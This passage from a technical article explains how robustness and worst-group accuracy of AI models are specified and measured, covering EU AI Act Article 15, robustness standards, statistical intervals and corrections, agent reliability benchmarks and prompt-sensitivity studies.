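The declared rule averages over severities, which is more lenient than Freiesleben and Grote's definition, which would apply the tolerance to each dose separately. A classifier that caught 92%, 92% and 84% of collapsed lungs would pass, although it misses eight more in every hundred at the lowest dose. A hospital that often uses that dose should apply the tolerance to each dose separately.

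The exclusions are as important as the rest of the table because they let a buyer see that a pass would not be evidence of how well the classifier performs at another hospital or on children.

### What Article 15 requires

In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those caused by interaction with people or other systems. They must also resist outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour, for instance through adversarial examples. If a system keeps learning after release, its developer must limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later operation.

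Article 15 requires providers, the companies responsible for these systems, to state accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but it has no matching rule for perturbations. Article 13, which covers the instructions in more detail, requires them to include the level of robustness against which the provider tested the system. Neither article prescribes a test.

Of the four parts of the definition, Article 15 covers only the kinds of change, naming a few broad ones, and leaves the target, domain and tolerance to be settled elsewhere. It requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods "as appropriate", with no deadline. A provider could therefore test mild blur, accept a large drop in performance and describe the result as appropriate, and an inspector relying on Article 15 alone would have no number to dispute it with.

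These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include education, employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The chest X-ray classifier would normally belong to the second category. For machinery, the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

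Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A private clinic could therefore keep using an unchanged classifier from 2027 that never met Article 15.

### The state of the standards

The Act relies on technical standards for the missing detail. Tamponi and colleagues explain that a provider who follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has recognised for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the law.

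ISO/IEC 24029 is the international series on this subject, and it covers only neural networks. Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2021) is a technical report that gives background on existing methods. European standards bodies adopted it as CEN-CENELEC's *ISO/IEC TR 24029-1* (2023). Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) explains how to select and use formal methods, which prove that a network has some robustness property. Tamponi and colleagues noted in late 2025 that Europe had not adopted Part 2.

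Part 3 is the closest to the tests described here because it concerns statistical methods. ISO lists it as a draft on which voting has closed, a step the ISO/IEC project record dates to 28 April 2026. According to its summary, Part 3 will give guidance on how to select, apply and manage these methods, but it may not name perturbations or tolerances.

Europe is also writing its own standard, prEN 18229-2, on accuracy and robustness for the AI Act. The comment period on a first draft closed on 6 January 2026, according to the Serbian standards catalogue (ISS, *prSRPS EN 18229-2*). The German catalogue (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*) describes the standard as not specific to any sector and lists a 2026 version dated January 2027, so a revised draft seems to be on the way.

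A standard that covers every sector can require providers to declare their perturbations, but it can hardly specify how much motion blur a chest X-ray classifier should withstand. Tamponi and colleagues therefore propose adding standards for particular fields, each with its own catalogue of perturbations, and a shared collection of test methods that providers can help to update. They argue that the Commission's request to the standards bodies supports this approach, since it calls for at least a range of technical options suited to a system's purpose. But the general standards are already late enough to have delayed the law, and field-specific ones would take more time because radiologists, road engineers and others would have to agree on numbers that few of them have had to write down before.

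## How precisely can these numbers be measured?

A test set is a sample, so a model's score on it only estimates the model's accuracy on all similar inputs. Estimates for small groups are the least reliable, and worst-group accuracy (WGA) is often the accuracy on a small group.

### The margin of error for one group

If a model gets a share a of n independent examples right, then:

standard error = √(a × (1 − a) ÷ n)

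95% interval ≈ a ± 1.96 × standard error

In the road-sign example, model A read 80 of 200 night pictures correctly. The standard error is 3.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval is 40% plus or minus about 7 points, or 33% to 47%. If testers drew many samples of 200 and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain A's true accuracy at night. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many pictures.

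This formula works badly for small groups. If a model gets six out of six right, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which is absurd after six examples. Even with 100 questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that intervals of this type contained the true value only 92.5% of the time instead of 95%. It recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which contains every possible true accuracy that would put the observed score within 1.96 standard errors. With z = 1.96:

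Wilson interval = [a + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(a(1 − a) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

| Correct answers | Simple interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 80 of 200 | 33.2% to 46.8% | 33.5% to 46.9% |
| 45 of 50 | 81.7% to 98.3% | 78.6% to 95.7% |
| 19 of 20 | 85.4% to 104.6% | 76.4% to 99.1% |
| 6 of 6 | 100% to 100% | 61.0% to 100% |

Both formulas assume that the examples are independent. If the 200 night pictures came from 20 drives, ten from each, and results within a drive had a correlation of 0.3, they would give only about as much precision as 54 independent pictures. The margin would grow from 7 points to 13.

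Treating several recordings from the same speaker as independent can change a study's conclusions. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, reanalysed the errors of five commercial speech-recognition systems on 4,282 recordings from only 105 speakers. When they treated every recording as independent, they found strong evidence that race and gender interacted, beyond the separate effect of each. When they first averaged each speaker's errors, the uncertainty intervals became much wider and the evidence for an interaction disappeared, although the separate effects remained.

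### Why the lowest score is usually too low

Suppose a model is 90% accurate on each of ten groups and the test has 50 examples per group. Its true WGA is 90%, but some groups will score below 90% by chance, and the measured WGA is the lowest score. Each score has a standard error of 4.24 points, and the lowest of ten values from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors below the mean. The expected measured WGA is therefore about 90 − 1.54 × 4.24 = 83.5%.

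That calculation uses a normal approximation. An exact one gives 83.1% for ten groups, and the bias grows with the number of groups:

| Number of groups, 50 examples each | Expected WGA when every group's true accuracy is 90% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% |
| 4 | 85.5% |
| 10 | 83.1% |
| 20 | 81.5% |
| 50 | 79.5% |

If one laboratory tests a model on four groups and another tests an equally good model on 50, the first model will seem six points better on average. Larger groups reduce the problem. With 500 examples in each of ten groups, the expected worst-group accuracy is about 88%.

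Testing both models on the same groups helps, but the bias can still differ between the models. The bias is largest when a model does about equally well on every group, because any group could then have the lowest score by chance. Model A's night score of 40% is so far below its other scores that night will almost always be the worst group, so its WGA has almost no bias.

Measured gaps between groups have a similar bias. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, split 5,000 simulated people into equal groups, varying the number of groups from five to 150, and tried six summaries of the differences, including the gap between the best and worst groups. All six exaggerated the differences, and the exaggeration grew with the number of groups. A developer who compared a model's results across 40 languages and across 15 age bands could therefore conclude that performance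 varies more by language than by age, even if the true variation is the same.

The bootstrap, a common way to calculate intervals, does not fix this. It draws new samples from the test data with replacement and recalculates the score on each. The observed group accuracies already contain sampling noise, and resampling adds more. In the ten-group example, a typical bootstrap WGA would be about 81%, even further from the true 90%. In Lum and colleagues' simulations with 100 equally accurate groups, 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups never contained the true value of zero.

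One way to correct the variance between groups is to subtract the amount that sampling noise would produce, including the noise that the bootstrap adds. On census data, the uncorrected intervals showed clear differences by race and age in how often a model identified people with high incomes, but the corrected intervals included zero. The correction helps measure how much groups differ in general, but it doesn't estimate worst-group accuracy.

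### Intervals for the worst group

An ordinary interval around the lowest score is also misleading, because the tester picked that group for its low score. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated the same problem with the highest score, picking the top-scoring candidate and calculating an ordinary 90% interval for it. Fewer than 1% of the intervals contained the true value when the candidates did not really differ, compared with 78% when the differences were moderate and 89% when they were large.

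*Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) explains that medical researchers have the same problem when they search a trial for the patients who responded best or worst to a drug. Declaring the groups in advance prevents a tester from searching for one with poor performance, but it doesn't remove the bias from taking the minimum across groups.

One remedy is to widen the intervals so that all of them are likely to contain their groups' true accuracies at once. With ten groups, the Bonferroni method divides the 5% chance of error by ten and gives each group a 99.5% interval. Suppose each group has 50 examples and the worst group gets 40 right, or 80%. If every group's true accuracy were 90%, there would be a 22% chance that at least one scored 80% or lower. The worst group's ordinary 95% Wilson interval, 67% to 89%, excludes 90%, but its Bonferroni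 interval, 61% to 91%, includes it.

These simultaneous intervals also give an interval for the true WGA, from the lowest of the ten lower limits to the lowest of the ten upper limits. They are less reliable for the true accuracy of the particular group that scored lowest. In another simulation by Neufeld and colleagues, Bonferroni intervals with a target of 90% contained the selected candidate's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when chance had put the wrong candidate first.

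Testing which groups differ from the rest requires a similar correction. Running 20 independent tests at the 5% level on a model with no real differences gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Holm's method reduces this risk by setting stricter thresholds for the p-values (the probability of seeing a difference at least as large if there were no real difference). With four groups, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 4, the next with 0.05 ÷ 3 and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. For p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20, it counts the first two as real differences.

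The Benjamini–Hochberg method would accept three, because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings rather than the chance of any false alarm. It is reasonable for a search that will lead to more testing, while Holm's method is safer for a final report. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers both and applies them to every comparison, including any a user might have preferred to leave out. Correction covers only the groups in the calculation. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) applies Holm's method across six groups but acknowledges that its intervals do not include uncertainty from how the researchers selected those groups.

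Testers can also find the worst group on one half of the data and measure its accuracy on the other half. Because they don't use the second half to choose the group, an ordinary interval is valid, even if they explored the first half without a plan. The estimate is less precise, however. With 100 night pictures instead of 200, A's margin of error grows from about 7 points to 10. *Valuing Winners* (2026) suggests recovering some of the lost precision by swapping the halves, repeating the process and averaging the two results.

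The group that scores lowest on the first half may also be the wrong one. Because no group's true accuracy can be below the true WGA, a split estimate is on average correct or too high. The ordinary minimum is on average correct or too low. A tester with enough data can report both, and if they are close, the choice of method hardly matters.

### Borrowing strength from other groups

None of these methods helps much with a tiny group. Herlihy and colleagues describe a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients. Of the 2,689 women, 620 are over 80, and only six of those 620 are Hispanic. If a model is right about five of the six, the Wilson interval for its accuracy runs from 44% to 97%. Dividing the patients by race, sex and age gives 32 groups, nearly half of which have fewer than 25 patients. Testers often drop such groups or merge them into an "other" category.

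Herlihy and colleagues instead estimate each group's score partly from related groups. Their structured regression predicts a score as a sum:

group score = baseline + effect of race + effect of sex + effect of age + effect of this particular combination

The model can also include other features, such as how many times patients in the group had been in hospital. Its effects are fitted to the observed scores, with more weight for larger groups and a penalty (the lasso) for every effect that isn't zero. Without the penalty, the combination effects would reproduce the observed scores exactly, and with a very large one, every group would get the same score. Cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model on part of the data and checks it on the rest, selects a penalty in between.

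To test the method, Herlihy and colleagues treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the whole population, drew samples of 5,000 and compared the estimates with the true values. The estimates were much more accurate than the raw scores, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. The confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Two older and simpler methods, James–Stein and empirical Bayes, gave similarly accurate estimates, but the researchers knew of no standard way to calculate intervals for them.

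Empirical Bayes shows most clearly what borrowing strength does:

estimate = overall average + w × (group score − overall average)

w = variance between groups ÷ (variance between groups + squared standard error of the group)

Suppose the overall accuracy is 88%, true group accuracies typically differ from it by 5 points, and two groups each score 50%. For a group of 620 patients, w is about 0.94 and the estimate is 52%. For a group of six, w is about 0.12 and the estimate is 83%. The second estimate is sensible if the group's low score was bad luck, but it conceals a serious problem if the model does fail half of those patients.

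*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar sum but assumes that the effects are normally distributed. It sets the typical size of each kind of effect with Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which estimates the method's error from the test data without knowing the true accuracies. SureMap can also combine results from several organisations that test the same model, using only group averages, group sizes and an estimate of the variance. Combining results from 50 US states and territories in this way roughly halved the average error of the raw scores for a typical one, but increased it for two. On 20 sets of speech recordings, the error was 2 to 3.5 times smaller.

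Each method makes an assumption that testers should check. Structured regression assumes that most possible effects, including those particular to one combination, are small or zero. SureMap assumes that individual results vary equally in every group, so a group's standard error depends only on its size. This is wrong when accuracy differs a lot between groups, because the variance is 0.25 in a group with 50% accuracy and 0.09 in a group with 90%. Khodak and colleagues also warn that SureMap is biased towards finding less disparity, so it can make a model look fairer than it is.

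Testers can also create artificial test data. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) train a generative model on the real test set to produce more examples of a small group. They report better estimates for small groups than with real data alone, but the artificial examples are only as realistic as the generator. I think testers should use all of these methods to decide where to collect more data, and always publish the raw counts beside the adjusted scores (for example, "3 of 6 correct, adjusted estimate 83%") so that readers can see how much evidence there is.

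### The meval toolbox

*meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) is free software that does many of these calculations for medical imaging models. It needs a table of the model's predictions, the correct answers and the patients' recorded attributes, but not the model itself. The user sets the minimum group size and the maximum number of attributes to combine. The software calculates Wilson intervals for scores such as accuracy and sensitivity and bootstrap intervals for other scores, and it applies Holm's correction to its tests.

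Comparing every pair of groups would require a huge number of tests, so meval compares each group with its "complement", the patients who differ on every attribute that defines the group. For example, it compares women under 25 with men aged 25 or over. It then shuffles the group memberships many times and recalculates the difference to test whether it could be due to chance. In this example, men under 25 and women aged 25 or over are in neither group, so a significant result does not show whether age, sex or their combination is responsible.

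Sutariya and Petersen tried the software on two sets of images. On skin photographs, accuracy differed significantly between groups but AUC did not. They attribute the accuracy differences mainly to how common cancer was in each group. On 1,757 chest X-rays, a model's specificity for the label "no finding" differed significantly between racial groups, but AUC did not. The model ranked patients about equally well in each group, but using a single decision threshold produced different error rates. Changing the threshold might therefore help more than retraining the model.

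### Comparing clean and perturbed results in pairs

Perturbation tests have an advantage over group tests, because the clean and perturbed scores come from the same items. A picture that is hard to classify when clean is usually hard when blurred too, so much of the luck in choosing the pictures cancels out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparisons for this reason. In symbols:

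variance of the drop = variance of clean score + variance of perturbed score − 2 × their covariance

Suppose a tester blurs 1,000 pictures and gets these results:

| | Blurred: right | Blurred: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: right | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Clean: wrong | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Total | 875 | 125 | 1,000 |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 87.5%. If the tester treated the two scores as coming from different pictures, the drop would be 2.5 points plus or minus 2.8, which is compatible with no drop at all. McNemar's test looks only at the 75 pictures where the result changed. If blur had no overall effect, about as many would change in each direction:

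McNemar statistic = (50 − 25)² ÷ (50 + 25) = 8.3

A value this large would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time. The paired interval for the drop is 2.5 ± 1.7 points, so the data show a loss, but it could be less than one point or more than four.

The same test can compare two models on one group, because both answer the same questions, but it can't compare men with women, who are different people. If each question has several paraphrases, testers should calculate intervals by resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this, and cites Messing (2026), who found that standard errors in typical language-model tests are 40 to 60% too small.

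### When the model's answers vary

Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Some answers will therefore change after a paraphrase even if the paraphrase has no effect. Testers can measure how often answers change by chance by running the original questions at least twice. If 8% of answers change between those two runs and 12% change after paraphrasing, most of the changes after paraphrasing would probably have happened without it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a similar check, comparing two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero.

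Random variation makes the average drop in accuracy less precise without biasing it, but it does bias the worst result over several paraphrases, because each paraphrase is another chance for a wrong answer even if paraphrasing has no effect. Testers should therefore compare the worst of five paraphrases with the worst of five runs of the original wording. Comparing it with a single run would make paraphrasing look more harmful than it is.

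Averaging several answers to each question reduces this noise, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends it. Averaging does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions, so 100 questions with ten answers each are still a sample of 100 questions.

### Wrong labels limit the score

Intervals also don't account for errors in the answer key. If 4% of a group's labels are wrong, a perfect model will score 96% on that group, and collecting more data with the same error rate will not change this. A model can score higher only by reproducing some of the wrong labels.

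Label errors can limit measured accuracy much more in rare groups, because mislabelled examples from a large group can make up a large share of a small one. Suppose 10,000 photographs have roughly CelebA's proportions, with 4,100 non-blond men and 100 blond men, and annotators get the hair colour wrong in 1% of all pictures. They label 41 non-blond men as blond and one blond man as non-blond, so only 99 of the 140 pictures labelled "blond men" are correct. Measured against these labels, a perfect model would score 99% average accuracy but only 71% WGA.

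Errors in the attribute have a different effect because they put correctly labeled examples in the wrong group. If the records list 14 blond women as men, those women are counted with the blond men. A model that correctly classifies 40% of blond men and 95% of blond women would then score about 47% on the group, so it would look more accurate on blond men than it is.

The worst group is often small enough for people to check every label in it. They should do this without seeing the model's answers, as with perturbed inputs. Even standard benchmarks contain label errors, and researchers have published corrected labels for Waterbirds.

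### How many examples does a five-point gap need?

Testers should work out before the test how many examples they need. A common aim is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. For two separate groups of equal size with accuracies a and b:

examples per group = 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] ÷ (a − b)²

The number 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)² before rounding, where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. To detect a gap between 90% and 85%:

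7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.05² = 683 examples per group

Distinguishing an accuracy of 50% from one of 45% requires about 1,560 examples per group. Distinguishing 90% from 85% requires 683 per group, or about 1,160 with a Bonferroni correction for ten such comparisons.

A perturbation test needs fewer because it uses pairs. If c is the share of items whose result changes in either direction and d is the drop:

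number of items = 7.85 × (c − d²) ÷ d²

Suppose blur turns 7% of answers from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, so c is 9% and d is 5 points. The tester then needs about 275 pictures. The specimen declaration for the chest X-ray classifier counts a group as measured if it has at least 100 cases of collapsed lung. If answers changed at the same rates there, the measured drop in sensitivity would have a margin of about 6 points. That is too wide to enforce the declared tolerance of 5 points reliably, so the minimum number of cases should be higher.

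In the road-sign test, most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 night pictures rather than the 7,000 daylight ones. If a model's true accuracy were 90% in daylight and 85% at night, the testers would detect the gap only about half the time. To detect it 80% of the time, they would need roughly 400 night pictures. Since night pictures are 2% of the total, getting 400 by random sampling would mean labelling about 20,000 pictures. It would be much cheaper to photograph 200 more signs at night and keep night's weight at 2% when calculating the average.

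## What do the measures show about language models and agents?

An image classifier normally gives the same answer each time it receives the same picture, and a tester can perturb only the picture. A language model can answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. An agent also depends on tools, databases and networks, which can change or fail even when its instructions stay the same.

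Someone testing an agent that changes flight bookings can reword the customer's request, make the airline's database return dates in another format, or make a flight search time out. The customer should end up with the same booking in each case, so the tester can compare the final state of the database with the correct one and ignore which steps the agent took.

### Running the same task more than once

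Rabanser and colleagues, who apply the accuracy ratio to agents, also measure how much results vary when nothing changes. They run each task several times and record the share of successful runs, p. Then:

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)², averaged over the tasks

The consistency score equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of runs that succeed. The variance of the results is p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4, so multiplying by 4 makes its maximum 1. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so consistency means little without accuracy.

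Another measure, pass^k, is the share of tasks on which all k runs succeed. Suppose two agents each succeed 80% of the time. One solves the same 80% of tasks in every run, while the other has an 80% chance of solving any task in each run. Pass^5 is 80% for the first agent and 33% for the second. A company could give the first agent only the tasks it can do, but the second could fail on any task.

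### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. In GAIA, an agent answers questions by searching the web, reading files and running code. The researchers used only the 165 questions in its validation split. In τ-bench, the agent serves a simulated airline customer and has to leave the booking database in the right state. Earlier reviewers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used the other 26.

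They ran every task five times with its original instructions and then made three kinds of change:

- **Paraphrases.** GPT-4o wrote five new versions of each task in the style of real users, with typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
- **Faults.** Each tool call had a 20% chance of triggering a fault, most often a timeout, a server error or a refusal because of too many requests.
- **Format changes.** Tools used different field names and different formats for dates and numbers.

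Most models had ratios near 1, the highest value the cap allows, for faults and format changes. The ratios varied more under paraphrasing, where most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench but several models lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench allows few valid sequences of tool calls, which limits the effect of a slight misreading. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question differently may start a different web search and build its later steps on the results. The latest models were generally a little more robust to paraphrasing.

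The researchers find it counterintuitive that agents cope better with technical failures than with new wording. But their fault test was milder than it would have been if agents had seen errors in 20% of calls, the rate at which faults were injected. In the published pseudocode, the software around each tool retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error, and the retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. An error therefore reaches the agent in only 2.1% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). An agent that makes ten calls would see at least one error in about 19% of tasks, compared with 89% if every fault reached it.

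The format changes were also limited. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they did not simulate larger disruptions, such as a database moving to a new structure or a tool changing version.

Some paraphrases changed the difficulty of the task. One published GAIA-style example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Its paraphrase mentions France and asks for the population of Paris, which saves the agent two steps. In another example, from a stronger setting that the main results don't use, "3 checked bags" becomes three bags, which could change the correct baggage fee.

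Scores may also depend on which model writes the paraphrases. *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026), a benchmark of questions about scientific data, reports that models generally score higher on their own paraphrases than on another model's, perhaps because they resolve their own ambiguities more easily. Using one paraphraser for every model gives them all the same wording but could still favour models that write like the paraphraser.

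Rabanser and colleagues list several other limits. Their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. They ran each benchmark with only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools), and another could give different results. They also set temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero where possible. Agents may need a higher temperature to reach their best accuracy, and could then be less reliable than these results suggest.

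### What one task is worth

With only 26 tasks, small changes in the number of successes have a large effect on the ratio. If an agent solves 20 tasks with the original instructions and 19 after paraphrasing, its ratio is 19 ÷ 20 = 0.95. If it solves 21, the ratio of 1.05 is capped at 1. On GAIA, one fewer success from a baseline of 100 would lower the ratio only to 0.99.

The cap also makes the average ratio too low when perturbations have no effect, because it lowers ratios that chance pushes above 1 but leaves those below 1 unchanged. Suppose an agent has a 75% chance of solving each of the 26 tasks, with or without a perturbation. If the testers run each task once with the perturbation and once without, the expected capped ratio is about 0.94. With five runs of each, it is about 0.97. An agent with a ratio of 0.97 may therefore perform just as well under perturbation.

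Repeated runs reduce this noise but do not add tasks, and 26 tasks cover few of the ways a request can go wrong. An agent that solves 20 of them has a 95% Wilson interval from 58% to 89% for its accuracy on similar tasks. Testers should publish uncapped ratios along with the success counts used to compute them.

### ReliabilityBench

*ReliabilityBench* tests agents by combining repeated runs, changed instructions and faults on 20 simulated tasks, five each in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. It tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o in two agent designs, ReAct and Reflexion. ReAct alternates between reasoning and calling tools, and Reflexion also has the model reflect on its failures.

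The benchmark defines perturbation and fault levels up to 0.3, but the experiments used perturbation levels of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 and fault levels of 0 and 0.2. With two runs per combination, each model had 480 runs. The experimental version of level 0.2 also included paraphrases and mid-task corrections, which the formal definition includes only at level 0.3, so the test was harder than the definition suggests.

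| | Success, original instructions | Success, level 0.2 | Absolute drop | Accuracy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, both designs | 96.9% | 88.1% | 8.8 points | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o, both designs | 95.0% | 88.8% | 6.3 points | 0.93 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, ReAct | 97.5% | 90.0% | 7.5 points | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Reflexion | 96.3% | 86.3% | 10.0 points | 0.90 |

Gemini's successes fell from 155 out of 160 runs to 141. Each task accounts for eight runs, so all 14 lost successes could come from two tasks that became nearly impossible after rewording, which would be a different problem from a small loss on every task.

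The results for faults are less clear. *ReliabilityBench* reports drops of 7.5 points for ReAct and 10 for Reflexion at fault level 0.2. In a separate experiment at the same level, agents succeeded in 96.3% of runs with mixed faults, so faults can have lowered overall success by at most 3.7 points. When that experiment tested fault types one at a time, agents succeeded in 75 of 80 runs with rate limits (93.8%) and 79 of 80 with timeouts (98.8%). A difference of four runs is too small to establish that rate limits are harder.

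The paper recommends simpler agent designs, partly because ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52, but that difference could be due to chance. The paper also warns that single-run success overstates reliability by 20–40%, though none of its results shows a gap that large. The two models tested are also old, and the tasks are simple enough that newer models might solve nearly all of them.

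### How much does the wording of a prompt matter?

Prompt sensitivity appeared very large in research on older models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation problems, cites earlier work in which subtle formatting changes moved LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 points. GPT-3.5's accuracy varied by up to 56 points between formats, but the median variation across 53 tasks was 6.4 points.

In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) took everyday requests, added ten paraphrases of each, and had GPT-4 Turbo compare a model's answers with its own. Llama-2-70B-chat's average score was 32.2% with the original wordings, 9.4% with the worst wording of each request, and 54.9% with the best.

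The 9.4% is based on the worst wording of each request, chosen after seeing the results, so no single style of writing would produce it. The worst wording also varied by model, and the Llama models all shared the same one on only 2% of requests, so developers can't fix the problem by publishing a list of phrases to avoid.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how testers score answers. A common method for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities a model assigns to the listed options, without having it write an answer. Other methods search the written answer for an exact pattern and can miss a correct answer that is worded differently.

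One study tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, which changed the instructions and answer format but not the question. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates was 28 points with the probability method and 0.5 points when another language model judged whether the written answers were correct. Switching to the language-model judge also raised the average correlation between model rankings under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open models.

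People who checked a sample of the answers largely agreed with the language-model judge. Individual answers can change even when the average stays steady. Across the six benchmarks, correctness was the same under all 12 templates for 73% of questions and varied for the other 27%. The models always output the most probable next word, so random sampling does not explain these changes.

Faghih and colleagues found the same pattern when they reworded the questions. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, but its grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade on 13.9% of questions. Such differences can matter a lot to someone who asks a question once, even if they matter little when comparing average scores.

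Testers should decide whether a badly formatted answer counts as wrong based on how the product will use it. A person can understand "the second option" as well as "B", but a program that accepts only a letter may reject it, so the failure is real in that setting.

### Newer models and worst-case wording

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. It sorted perturbations into four categories and recorded the largest drop in each. The table shows these drops in percentage points, averaged over the benchmarks. Padding means extra characters such as spaces or quotation marks around the prompt, and added context includes personas and emotional phrases.

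| | Typing and spacing errors | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typing errors lowered every model's accuracy, but most models lost almost no accuracy on paraphrased questions, perhaps because GPT-4o tidied up the questions when it paraphrased them. Rabanser and colleagues instead used paraphrases with deliberate errors and fragments, so "robust to paraphrasing" can refer to very different tests.

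The models had to answer with a letter, so some losses may again come from formatting. Romanou and colleagues ran each condition only once, and taking the largest drop in a category tends to select results that were low by chance. GPT-5 used minimal reasoning, and its losses might be smaller with more reasoning.

They also calculate how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording. Let p be the share of versions of a question that the model gets right. Then:

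item variance = the variance of p across questions

prompt variance = the average of p(1 − p)

brittleness = prompt variance ÷ (item variance + prompt variance)

Two models with the same accuracy can have very different brittleness. A model has a brittleness of 0 if it gets every version of 80% of the questions right and every version of the rest wrong, and a brittleness of 1 if it gets 80% of the versions of every question right. When each version is run only once, prompt variance also includes any random variation in the answers, so the researchers treat it as an upper limit on the effect of wording.

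Wording can reportedly account for up to half of a model's variance, but this share, called brittleness, can be high even when the model is rarely wrong. Suppose a model gets every version of 96% of questions right and half the versions of each of the other 4%. Its accuracy is 98%, its prompt variance is 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.010 and its total variance is 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196, so its brittleness is 0.51. A model that gets the same 96% right but always fails on the other 4% has a brittleness of 0, although it is no better on any question. Brittleness is therefore useful for finding the source of errors, but a poor way to choose between models.

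Large effects still occur in newer models. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.4 decided whether contract clauses contained a promise not to sue. With worked examples in the prompt, it answered "yes" almost every time and got 83 of 154 cases right (53.9%). Without them, it got 143 right (92.9%). Removing the examples took away information as well as changing the format, so this was not a pure rewording. Still, a developer who had tried only the first prompt would have badly underestimated the model.

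### Are larger models less sensitive?

The evidence on model size is mixed, partly because researchers measure different things. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compares the best and worst accuracy of each of ten models across several kinds of prompt. On SST-2, where a model labels film reviews as positive or negative, the gap was 20 percentage points for a one-billion-parameter model, 3 for a three-billion-parameter model and 92 for a seven-billion-parameter model. The correlation between size and the gap was weak and could easily be due to chance.

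A gap of 92 points means the model's worst accuracy was at most 8%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model probably answered in a form the scoring rejected, or reversed its labels. The model is unlikely to have lost the ability to recognise a positive review.

In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 50 models and found that larger ones were less sensitive to prompt changes. They measured sensitivity by how a prompt change alters the effects of combinations of input words on the model's output score. These effects can change without changing the final answer, so the finding need not conflict with results based on accuracy.

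In the tests by Romanou and colleagues, the four worst-case drops averaged 11.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 5.7 for the 70B version. For Qwen models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, they averaged 4.6, 6.6 and 3.6 points. Size seems to help in some families, but each model's robustness still has to be tested.

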